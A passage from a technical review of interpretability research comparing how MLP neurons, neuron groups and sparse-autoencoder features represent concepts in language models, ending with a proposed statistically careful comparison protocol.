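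Still, some of the dense features seemed interpretable to him. Their weights were also less evenly distributed than random weights would be, so the neuron axes mattered even for features that no small set of neurons explained.

### Concepts in small groups of neurons

Between one neuron per concept and a dense spread lies the possibility that each concept has a small group of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was specific to red. One also responded to "transparent", another to various colours, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". In simplified form:

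| Word | Neuron 5039 | Neuron 7405 | Neuron 10102 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| transparent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| teddy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron separates "red" from the other words with an AUC of 0.83, while their sum separates it perfectly. One of the team's own transcoders contained features whose strongest activations were all on "red", so here a learned dictionary seems to improve on the neurons.

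Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups directly. Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, works without labels:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the activations of one layer's MLP neurons in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token.
2. Choose a number of features k. Fill a matrix Z (neurons × features) and a matrix Y (features × tokens) with random numbers.
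3. Adjust Z and Y in turn so that A ≈ ZY, while keeping all entries of Y at zero or above.
4. In each column of Z, keep only a small percentage of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the others to zero. Each feature is then a limited group of neurons.
5. To find out what a group responds to, read the tokens with the largest entries in its row of Y.

Since Y has no negative entries, the method can only add features to build each token's activations. This tends to make features correspond to recognisable parts. Z may contain negative weights because gated neurons can have negative activations.

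In the concept detection test, a language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences that expressed the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average similarity to the first set and its average similarity to the second. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than three-quarters of the features scored above zero, which only requires a slightly higher average similarity to the sentences that expressed the description. Overall, the features did about as well as or better than those of public SAEs on the MLP output, and better than those of SAEs of the same size trained on the same neuron activations.

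In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the phrase "I think that". A language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The neuron groups scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. They often matched or outscored a supervised method that takes the average activations on sentences about the concept and subtracts the average on neutral sentences.

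Neither SAE baseline is ideal. The public SAEs contributed 100 features drawn at random from very large dictionaries, which probably include many narrow features. The factorization had only 100 features in total, so it had to find common patterns. The SAEs of equal size also had 100 features, far fewer than the number of neurons, although SAEs are meant to have more features than inputs. Shafran and colleagues did not test single neurons, so their results show that groups of neurons work, but don't show whether a group works better than the best neuron in it.

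Their study of weekdays shows that a group of neurons can distinguish concepts that some of its individual neurons do not. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday features raised the scores (logits) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons used by only one day's feature raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The model seems to represent Monday as a general weekday signal plus a correction, so one of the shared neurons would detect weekdays well but Mondays poorly.

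### Several meanings in one neuron

If one neuron belongs to several groups, it should be possible to separate its meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* with ROTATE, a method that uses the model's weights and no text.

The method starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. If a few tokens get extreme scores and the rest get scores near zero, the scores have high kurtosis, which Avrahamy and colleagues treat as a sign of a single meaning. In two older models, most neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts had unusually high kurtosis.

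ROTATE then looks for a nearby direction v with higher kurtosis by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards a clear meaning, and the rest keeps v close to the neuron. After finding a direction, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches per weight vector, so the number of channels doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

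They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each channel, a language model wrote sentences that matched its description and sentences that did not. The neuron was significantly more active on the matching sentences for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the layer. When they instead used the public SAE features closest to the neuron's weights, the figure was 33 to 49 per cent. The SAE features were at a disadvantage because they were not trained to split up a neuron.

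Removing a channel from the neuron's weights almost eliminated the neuron's activation on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. The test's design partly explains this result. The team assigned each text to the channel that best matched the text's activation vector, so removing that channel was bound to have the largest effect.

Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels of a neuron into one description and compared it with Transluce's. On texts that activated the neuron only moderately, a language model chose the new description in 63 to 69 per cent of cases. Incomplete descriptions may therefore account for some of the neurons' low scores in automated tests.

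### A model with known units

None of these studies can check its features against the units that Llama or Gemma actually uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a small language model whose units they know. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 strongest can be active on a token. The MLP output is then always a sum of at most 8 known directions, which is the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find.

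The restriction also made the neurons much easier to understand. A language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons predicted where they were active with an accuracy of 0.866, while guessing would give 0.5. For neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, the accuracy was 0.605.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the MLPs, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, as in the MLP. They matched each true neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24. The SAE thus found only part of the structure, although it could have represented the correct solution.

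The transcoder stayed well ahead when the team changed the number of active features or how they were selected, which is some evidence against the idea that its advantage comes from having the same form as the MLP it imitates. Access to the MLP's input probably helps, because the transcoder has to learn when each neuron is active as well as what it adds. Its recovery was still far from perfect.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar limits when they trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate an MLP from Gemma 3 4B. One of the same size matched 72.6 per cent of the original neurons, and one half the size matched 28.2 per cent. A neuron missing from a dictionary may therefore still be important in the model.

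Korznikov and colleagues also used the known units to observe neurons becoming polysemantic. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with a typical original neuron, while about 150 original neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with one new neuron. One of the new neurons combined signals for body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

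A fairly small group of neurons can thus represent a concept, even though each of those neurons also helps represent many other concepts. However, the new MLP was trained only to imitate a single layer, and a language model trained on text from the start may distribute its concepts across neurons differently.

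## Why neurons separate concepts better in some layers, models and tasks

Within one model, one neuron can be active almost only on French text while another responds to many unrelated phrases. Much of the evidence on where each kind occurs comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who probed for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. They studied only models that were already trained, so their results show where neurons that respond to a single concept occur, but not what causes them. Most experiments that vary the training use toy networks.

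### Mixed neurons and context neurons in Pythia

The seven models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons across all layers. Their MLPs have no gates and use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. The concepts included parts of speech, the language of a text and the occupation of a named person. For each concept and layer, Gurnee and colleagues fitted sparse probes to the MLP neurons, using from 256 neurons down to one, and measured the probes' F1 scores on new data.

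In the early layers, they looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each of 21 phrases, they compared 2,000 texts ending in the phrase with 8,000 ending in a pair that shared one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly for every phrase. In a wider sample of text, though, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

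Looking only at the strongest activations would have hidden this. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so it would seem to have one very narrow meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found much the same for bigrams in Gemma 3 4B, a gated model, where single neurons got near-perfect scores despite being most active on something else.

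A few neurons that each respond to many things can still identify a phrase together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different things. Their summed activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. The neuron axes also mattered, since the best 50 individual neurons for a phrase scored higher than the best 50 random combinations of neurons.

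In the middle layers, the team found what they call *context neurons*, which are active on nearly every token of one kind of text and on little else. Examples include neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. The Go neuron is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that also use it.

Gurnee and colleagues then set individual context neurons to zero. This made the model worse at predicting text in the neuron's own context and had almost no effect elsewhere, so these neurons affect the model's predictions as well as correlating with the context. But they don't separate contexts perfectly. The French neuron is also active on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in code comments. The researchers stress that they can't rule out rare additional meanings, because finding them would require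 searching billions of tokens.

### Depth

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that early layers mainly assemble tokens into words and phrases. A neuron can detect a phrase by computing

h = ReLU(x + y − 1),

where x is 1 if the first word is present and y is 1 if the second is. The result is 1 for the full phrase and 0 for either word alone. The negative constant, the neuron's *bias*, filters out the single words. There are far more phrases than neurons, so each neuron has to serve many of them.

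In an idealised model of such sharing, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination was most common in the early layers, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first quarter of the MLPs has considerably more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect, since weights can be large for other reasons. The measure also can't be applied directly to Llama-type models because their MLPs have no biases (*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, 2024).

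The transcoders in Gemma 3 4B nevertheless fit the same pattern. Close copies of single neurons account for almost none of the feature activity in the first few layers and for much of it in later layers. Luo et al. tested only a middle layer of each Llama model, where context neurons would be most likely if Llama resembles Pythia. Their neuron scores may therefore be higher than they would have been near the input.

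Depth itself probably doesn't determine how well neurons separate concepts. If early neurons mix concepts because they detect phrases, then separation depends on which concepts a layer computes. This explanation is an inference from trained models, because none of these studies changed what the early layers compute and retrained the model.

In the last layers, neurons may help turn concepts back into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is hard to test. A neuron that is active partway through "Eiffel Tower" could be producing the rest of the name or detecting the name from its first few letters.

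### Larger models have more neurons, and more concepts to fit into them

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the effect of size varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew. Size made little difference for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some very simple properties of tokens, the smallest models did best.

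Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models can learn rarer concepts, some of which then get their own neurons, and they can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A 1-D probe for capitals would then do worse on the large model, even though each of those neurons has a more specific meaning.

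Single neurons also matter less in larger models. Setting a French context neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. With only two models, the similarity between these ratios may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the larger model spreads the same work over many more neurons. A neuron in a larger model could therefore still detect French very well while having less effect on the loss.

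In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, extra neurons did not leave room for one concept per neuron. With 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, doubling the dimensions would double the number of concepts the network stores, so each dimension would be as crowded as before. This holds as long as concepts far outnumber dimensions, which is probably true of language models. Gurnee and colleagues think GPT-3 has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and people are only one kind of concept.

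A network can develop neurons that represent several concepts even when it has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks in which the random starting weights assigned several concepts to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty meant to encourage sparsity, could then keep them there.

The number of neurons affects how much concepts share neurons in toy experiments, but its effect in language models is uncertain. Neurons' lead over the layer output was wider in Llama 8B than in Llama 1B, but in the protein model ESM-2, neurons scored lower in the larger version. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the number of neurons, because larger models also differ in depth and in what they have learned.

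### Why rare concepts can share a unit

Shi and colleagues use a small example to show why frequency matters. Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, are each present on a share p of tokens, and a network has one unit for both. If the unit represents only A, the network misses B whenever it occurs, which gives an error rate of p. If the unit is instead 1 for A and −1 for B, its sign identifies the concept unless both are present. Then they cancel to 0, and the network gets both wrong. This happens on a share p² of tokens, so the total error rate is 2p².

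| Share of tokens with each concept | Errors per 1,000 tokens, unit represents only A | Errors per 1,000 tokens, unit is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 60% | 600 | 720 |

A second unit would eliminate the errors in the last column. For two concepts that each occur on one token in 1,000, this would prevent only 0.002 errors per 1,000 tokens, so training would only weakly favor using a second unit. For concepts 100 times as common, it would prevent 10,000 times as many errors.

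If the concepts occur at different rates p and q, the penalty for sharing is 2pq. A rare concept can therefore share with a fairly common one at a low penalty, but two common concepts collide often. If two concepts never occur together, there is no penalty for sharing, however common they are.

Gated neurons can use this arrangement directly because their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Some neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit do this, including one that is positive on "it" and negative on various Russian words. A GELU neuron can't become strongly negative, so two concepts that share one usually both raise its activation. The network then needs other neurons to tell them apart, as with "social security".

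Elhage and colleagues trained networks on two concepts with only one dimension to store them. They varied how rare the concepts were and how much errors on the second concept counted. Depending on these settings, the network left out the second concept, stored both in opposite directions, or used the whole dimension for the second concept. The solution changed abruptly as the settings varied.

In a network that stored five concepts as a pentagon, making one concept more common pushed the other four away from it. Making it much rarer led the network to stop storing it and arrange the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

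The exact threshold depends on the network. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model in which concepts can share dimensions only if the kurtosis of their values is above 3. A yes-or-no concept meets this condition if it is present less than about 21 per cent of the time or more than about 79 per cent. A more evenly divided concept gets either a whole dimension to itself or no dimension at all.

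These experiments changed the training data, so they directly test the effect of rarity. But the compressed values in these networks don't pass through a nonlinearity, so they resemble a residual stream more than a layer of MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of its inputs. Separate circuits would need two neurons per input, but when the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between them. So the same trade-off can occur in actual neurons, though this too was shown only in a toy task.

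### Phrases, languages and false statements

Some differences in neuron scores come from the concepts rather than the model. These are the main patterns in Pythia:

| Concept | Result with few neurons |
|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | Many near-perfect detectors, which also respond to unrelated phrases |
| Language or source of a text | Single neurons active almost only in that context |
| Sport of a named athlete | Single neurons in larger models, often for the sport in general |
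| Word beginnings and endings | Poor, although a dense probe does fairly well |
| True or false statement | Poor, with gains up to about 1,024 neurons |

Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because each one is rare and at most one can end at a given token. Each phrase is also either present or absent, with no borderline cases.

Whether a text is in French is harder to determine. The model has to combine many small clues, and the result is more like a probability than a yes-or-no answer, so small amounts of interference can look like weak evidence for French. French can also appear with almost any topic, so a neuron that responded to both French and baseball would often be ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues think these are the reasons such contexts get their own neurons.

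Mutual exclusivity complicates this account. A text is rarely in both French and Greek, so by the calculation above the two languages should be able to share a neuron with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of neurons that each represent one property of Python code and one of romance novels. Other parts of the model could determine which meaning applies, since the two kinds of text hardly ever overlap. A context neuron might likewise have a second meaning in texts that nobody checked.

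A concept can also need several neurons because it combines simpler concepts. Pythia has separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for sport. A probe for living female footballers would do badly with any one of these neurons and well with all three, even without superposition. A neuron may also match a broader concept than the label. The neurons for particular kinds of athlete respond to their sports in general, except the ice hockey neuron, which seems to respond to Canada.

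For false statements, a probe needed around 1,024 neurons to reach 90 per cent accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that even this probe detected falsehood, and suspect that it picked up many signs of an unexpected ending. The explanation for word beginnings and endings is different. These are properties of single tokens that the token's vector already contains, so the MLP does not need to compute them again.

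Because of these differences, any average over tasks depends on which tasks are chosen. The 113 tasks in Luo et al. include simple phrases as well as logical relations between sentences. A collection with more languages and fewer logical relations would probably have given neurons a higher average on the same models. A comparison of two models or layers therefore has to use the same concepts for both.

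### ReLU, GELU and gates

Gates might help neurons separate concepts more cleanly. The Llama models have gated neurons and the Pythia models do not, but the two families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) compares activation functions in otherwise similar networks, but it uses artificial data instead of language.

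Abedsoltan and colleagues train a network with a single layer of 4,096 neurons on inputs that fall into clusters. Each cluster has its own rule for the number the network must predict. In the simplest case, the rule depends on one direction in the input. The training data include the inputs and correct numbers but not the cluster labels. The researchers call a trained neuron *specialised* if its weights lie almost entirely in the directions that matter for one cluster. For a gated neuron, both weight vectors must meet this condition.

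They then measured how exclusively specialised neurons responded to their own clusters:

M = (mean squared activation in the neuron's own cluster) / (sum of the mean squared activations in all clusters).

A neuron that is active only in its own cluster has a score of 1. One that is equally active in all 50 clusters has a score of 0.02. These are the average scores of the specialised neurons:

| Data | ReLU | GELU | Gated ReLU | Gated SiLU (as in Llama) |
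|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters | 0.654 | 0.442 | 0.945 | 0.665 |
| 50 clusters | 0.969 | 0.660 | 0.985 | 0.655 |
| 50 clusters, three directions each | 0.981 | 0.718 | 0.996 | 0.588 |

Neurons with ReLU were more exclusive than neurons with the smooth functions GELU and SiLU, with or without a gate. This is plausibly because ReLU sets every negative value to zero, whereas GELU and SiLU let small values through. Adding a gate to ReLU also raised the score each time. But gated SiLU scored clearly higher than GELU in only one setting, about the same in another and lower in the third. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because SiLU and GELU also differ slightly.

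The score drops sharply when a neuron activates even weakly outside its own cluster. If a neuron's mean squared activation is 1 in its own cluster and 0.01 in each of 49 others, its activations elsewhere are typically a tenth as strong, and it would still be a near-perfect detector. But its score is only 1/1.49, or 0.67, close to the averages for the smooth functions. These weak activations may therefore have little effect on the AUC of the best neuron.

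The ranking also changes when all neurons that contributed to the prediction are counted, not just the specialised ones. Only 16 to 24 per cent of contributing ReLU neurons were specialised, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for GELU. Multiplying the specialised share by the proportion of specialised neurons with M above 0.5 gives the share of contributing neurons known to be both specialised and mostly exclusive. This share is 10 to 24 per cent for ReLU, 36 to 56 per cent for GELU, 42 to 95 per cent for gated ReLU, and 27 to 41 per cent for gated SiLU. The share of exclusive neurons could be higher, because the paper doesn't report M for neurons that aren't specialised.

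These experiments show that the activation function can affect how exclusive neurons are, but the claim that gating makes neurons cleaner in language models such as Llama is still a conjecture. The best results came from gated ReLU, which the Llama models don't use. The clusters in this data are also well separated and never overlap, while a sentence can be French, polite and about baseball at the same time.

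### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model has many separate MLPs in a layer and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If code and fiction go to different MLPs, the neurons in each have fewer concepts to distinguish, which could help them separate those concepts better. The model also has more neurons for the same amount of computation per token.

The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. Elhage and colleagues only suggest that superposition might help explain why such models perform well. Abedsoltan and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work on data with hidden clusters, in which a mixture-of-experts network found the clusters but an ordinary network under the same conditions did not. However, the ordinary networks that Abedsoltan and colleagues studied themselves also developed neurons for particular clusters, without a router. None of these studies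 measured the neurons of a mixture-of-experts language model.

### Neurons can be active often and still be selective

How often a neuron is active depends both on how many meanings it has and on how common those meanings are, so a rarely active neuron is not necessarily monosemantic, meaning that it has only one meaning. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* describes sparse activity as one of two common proxies for monosemanticity. The other is the measure of weights and biases from the Pythia study.

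Gurnee and colleagues' language data consist of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, with about 11 per cent of the texts in each. A neuron active on every French token and no others would be active on about 11 per cent of all tokens and have a perfect AUC for French. A neuron that responds to 1,000 unrelated phrases, each of which occurs once in 100,000 tokens, would be active on only 1 per cent of tokens but would be far less selective than the French neuron.

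In Gemma-2-2B, an exploratory measurement on a few short prompts found that MLP neurons were typically active above a threshold on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens. That is too often for neurons that stand only for rare phrases, but neurons for languages, grammatical roles or broad topics could be active that often, so activity alone can't show whether the neurons mix concepts. The percentage also depends on the threshold, since gated neurons are almost never exactly zero.

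### Training for cleaner neurons

Researchers have also tried to make neurons respond to one concept each. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied the neurons' starting biases. In toy networks with GELU, the share of neurons with one meaning peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, near the lowest point of the GELU curve. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong, which probably makes it easier for the neuron to learn to respond to a single concept.

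The share of clean neurons kept rising after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so two networks can predict equally well but differ in how clean their neurons are. Each network also kept a group of exactly 65 mixed neurons, one more than the number of entries in its input vector. Together, these neurons passed on a rough copy of the input, which doesn't require any of them to represent a single concept.

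Gurnee and colleagues are sceptical of attempts to remove superposition from language models. They think superposition is important to the models' performance, so they expect such attempts either to hide it or to produce uncompetitive models. They are referring to a 2022 Anthropic experiment with softmax linear units (SoLU), an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. A new activation function might hide superposition, for instance, by making each neuron's strongest activations appear to represent one concept while its weaker activations still represent others.

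OpenAI researchers have instead made the weights sparse, by training transformers with most weights forced to zero. A neuron with few incoming connections can combine fewer signals, so it should have fewer meanings. The main reported benefit is smaller and more clearly separated circuits, which doesn't necessarily mean that single neurons score better.

The most direct test on language is the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, whose neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. This is good evidence that restricting activity during training can make typical neurons clearer without making predictions worse, at least in a small model trained on children's stories. It is uncertain whether the same would hold in a large model trained on general text, with many more concepts per token.

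## How to run a fair comparison

The studies so far differ in which units they called neurons, which SAEs they used and how they found the best unit. None keeps all of these equal, so part of any reported gap may come from the method of comparison. The procedure below combines the strongest parts of these studies with some additions. From here on, "proposal" marks anything that doesn't come from these studies.

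1. Write down the question, the concepts and the main score before looking at results (proposal).
2. Record MLP neurons, MLP outputs and layer outputs at the same layer on the same texts.
3. Train or obtain several SAEs for each of these three vectors (proposal).
4. Give every kind of unit the same options for token pooling, signs, scaling and tuning.
5. Select units on training and validation texts only, then test them once on new texts.
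6. Report 1-D, k-sparse and dense probes together.
7. Compare methods task by task with a paired bootstrap (proposal).
8. Change the selected units and check which of the model's answers change.
9. Repeat the whole analysis on random controls.

### The question and the vectors

Neurons have tended to do better when researchers search for the best unit, and SAE features when they judge typical units. A team that chooses its question after seeing the scores could therefore make either one look better. A precise question specifies the layer, units, tasks and score. For example, in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, does the best MLP neuron for each of 113 concepts separate new texts with a higher AUC than the best feature of an SAE trained on those same neurons?

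The SAE's input matters to this comparison because the SAE in Luo et al. was trained on the layer output, not on the neurons. Suppose that neurons score 0.82, an SAE trained on the neurons scores 0.84, and an SAE trained on the layer output scores 0.76. Someone who saw only the scores for the neurons and the layer-output SAE would conclude that SAEs make separation worse, even though the SAE trained on the neurons improved it.

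SAEs on neuron activations are rare, perhaps because they are so large. With eight times as many features as input dimensions, an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 0.27 billion weights if trained on the MLP output and 3.3 billion if trained on the neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training an SAE with 0.34 billion weights took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, the SAE on Llama's neurons would take about five days.

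### The same options for every unit

Kantamneni et al. 2025 showed that pooling over tokens can make one method win if only that method benefits from it. But using the same pooling rule for every kind of unit isn't fair either, because taking the maximum over a text suits SAE features and harms layer-output coordinates. It is better to try the last token, the average and the maximum for each kind of unit, and choose among them using validation data (proposal). The dense probe on raw vectors should also have attention pooling as an option.

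A gated neuron can represent one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting each activation h into max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0) turns the 14,336 neurons of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B into 28,672 units. We propose splitting the coordinates of the MLP output and layer output the same way. SAE features don't need splitting because they are never negative.

We propose ranking units by their AUC on the training texts, because ranking by difference in means favours units with large values. Computing AUC only requires sorting each unit's values once, so it is feasible even for a large SAE.

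Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers should put as much effort into optimising baselines as into the new method. In their study, each baseline had ten settings to choose from. Such tuning makes almost no difference to the AUC of a 1-D probe but can matter a lot for sparse and dense probes.

### The best of 131,072 meaningless units

Suppose the validation set has 50 positive and 50 negative texts, and a unit's values have nothing to do with the label. Every ordering of the 100 texts is then equally likely. The AUC is the sum of the positive texts' ranks, minus a constant, divided by the number of positive–negative pairs. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative texts, the variance of that rank sum is n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12, so

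SD of AUC = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)] = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058.

A single meaningless unit will therefore usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. The best of many will score much higher. If the AUCs follow a bell curve and the units are independent, the expected maximum depends only on how many units there are:

| Meaningless units | Expected maximum, in SDs above the mean | Validation AUC of the best unit |
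|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (layer-output coordinates) | 3.6 | 0.71 |
| 14,336 (MLP neurons) | 3.9 | 0.73 |
| 131,072 (SAE features) | 4.4 | 0.76 |

These are the unit counts in Luo and colleagues' Llama 8B comparison. A study that reported validation scores on 100 texts would show the SAE leading the neurons by 0.03 even if no unit in the model were related to any concept. The true distribution has slightly thinner tails than a bell curve, which lowers the figures by less than 0.01.

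The independence assumption matters more, because real units are correlated, so 14,336 neurons behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The calculation also assumes that no two texts have the same value, which is false for SAE features. A feature active on only 3 of the 100 texts can't score above 0.53, and one that is never active scores exactly 0.5. Therefore, 0.76 is probably too high for a real SAE.

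A held-out test set removes this inflation. If the selected unit is unrelated to the concept and scored well on the validation texts only by chance, its AUC on new texts is 0.5 on average. But selection can still miss the best unit. Suppose each set of units contains one good unit with a true AUC of 0.75, and all the others are unrelated to the concept. The good unit has the best validation score about three-quarters of the time when there are 4,096 others, but slightly less than half of the time when there are 131,072. The average test AUC is then about 0.69 for the smaller set and 0.61 for the larger one, although both contain an equally good unit. So when units are selected on a small validation set, reporting validation scores favours the larger set of units, while reporting test scores favours the smaller one.

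More validation texts largely solve this. With 500 texts in each class, the standard deviation of a meaningless unit's score falls to 0.018, and the best of 131,072 such units reaches only about 0.58. Shortlisting units using the training texts also helps. Luo and colleagues kept 512 candidates of each kind. In the original example, with fewer validation texts, the best of 512 meaningless units would reach about 0.68, however many units the shortlist came from.

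The best unit in a larger set of units tends to be better on new texts too, so a test set doesn't correct for this advantage. To measure the effect, researchers can draw random subsets of each kind of unit and plot the best unit's test AUC against the number of units searched (proposal). A plot is better than a comparison at one equal size, because a subset of 4,096 SAE features leaves out most of the SAE's concepts.

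A test set protects against overfitting only if nobody uses it to make choices, including which SAE to use. Even then, it doesn't protect against shortcuts that appear in all three sets.

### From scores to a result

Comparing the 1-D and dense scores helps to tell whether an SAE has lost information about a concept or spread it over several features. The k-sparse scores show how many features it is spread over. Reasonable values of k are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

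The units in a sparse probe should complement one another, because the five units that work best individually may all detect the same part of a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted their SAE probes with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so tends to drop redundant units. This penalty should be an option for every kind of unit.

To compare two methods, one can use a paired bootstrap:

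1. For each task, subtract the SAE's test AUC from the neurons' test AUC.
2. Draw 113 of these differences at random, with replacement, and average them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

Pairing the scores by task gives a much narrower interval when the same tasks are hard for both methods. Suppose each method's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.16 across tasks, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The interval for the difference is then about ±0.02 with pairing and about ±0.04 without it, so a difference of 0.03 would be clear only with pairing.

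Some of the 113 tasks are closely related. Several are about the topic of a news article and several are about an athlete's sport, so a neuron that does well on one by chance may also do well on others. Sampling whole families of tasks instead of single tasks accounts for this (proposal).

### Adding an intervention

The intervention should use the units that won the detection test, since the point is to learn whether good detectors also control the model. An interchange intervention, such as replacing Toronto's country with Tokyo's, has the advantage that all the new values come from real prompts. Four reference scores make the result easier to interpret (proposal):

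- swapping no units
- swapping all units
- swapping a random set of the same size
- replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without any swap

The first two show what a method can score without separating the concepts, and the last shows how much damage the SAE itself causes.

A weak intervention can look precise, so it is best to try several strengths and compare the side effects of interventions that change the target by the same amount (proposal).

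The most direct comparison is between an MLP's neurons and an SAE trained on them, because intervening on either can change only what that MLP adds to the residual stream.

### Shuffled labels and rotated neurons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of check as a hypothesis test. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised versions of the problem, score each one the same way, and count how often a randomised version does as well as the real one. With 99 randomised versions, a real score above all of them has a p-value of 0.01. The paper lists several ways to randomise that rule out different explanations, including shuffling the labels, rotating the activations, and using random weights or partly trained models.

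Shuffling the labels removes any connection between texts and concepts but leaves the units, their correlations and the search unchanged. The best validation AUC on shuffled labels therefore shows how high a score the search alone can produce, and it doesn't require assuming that units are independent. Over repeated shuffles, the selected units should have an average AUC of 0.5 on the test set. A higher average means that test data influenced the selection. A shortcut such as text length needs a separate check, such as a probe that receives only the length, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and label.

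Randomly rotating the neuron activations tests whether the neuron axes matter. The rotation produces 14,336 new units, each a mixture of all the neurons. Together they carry the same information as the neurons, and a suitable dense probe scores the same on them. If the best rotated unit is as good as the best neuron, the neurons' lead over the layer output comes from their number or the information they carry, not from their particular axes. This control could settle whether the neurons' small lead in Llama 1B is real. Gurnee and colleagues ran a small version of it on two-word phrases and found that neurons beat random combinations. We propose scaling all the neurons to the same variance before rotating, because a few highly variable ones would otherwise dominate every rotated unit.

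### A model that has learned nothing

If a score is evidence of what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that it often isn't. They trained SAEs on the layer outputs of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of the same models:

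- In one, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the values in every weight matrix.
- In another, the same was true except that the model kept its trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- A third was the model as it stood before the first step of training.

Heap and colleagues then drew 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

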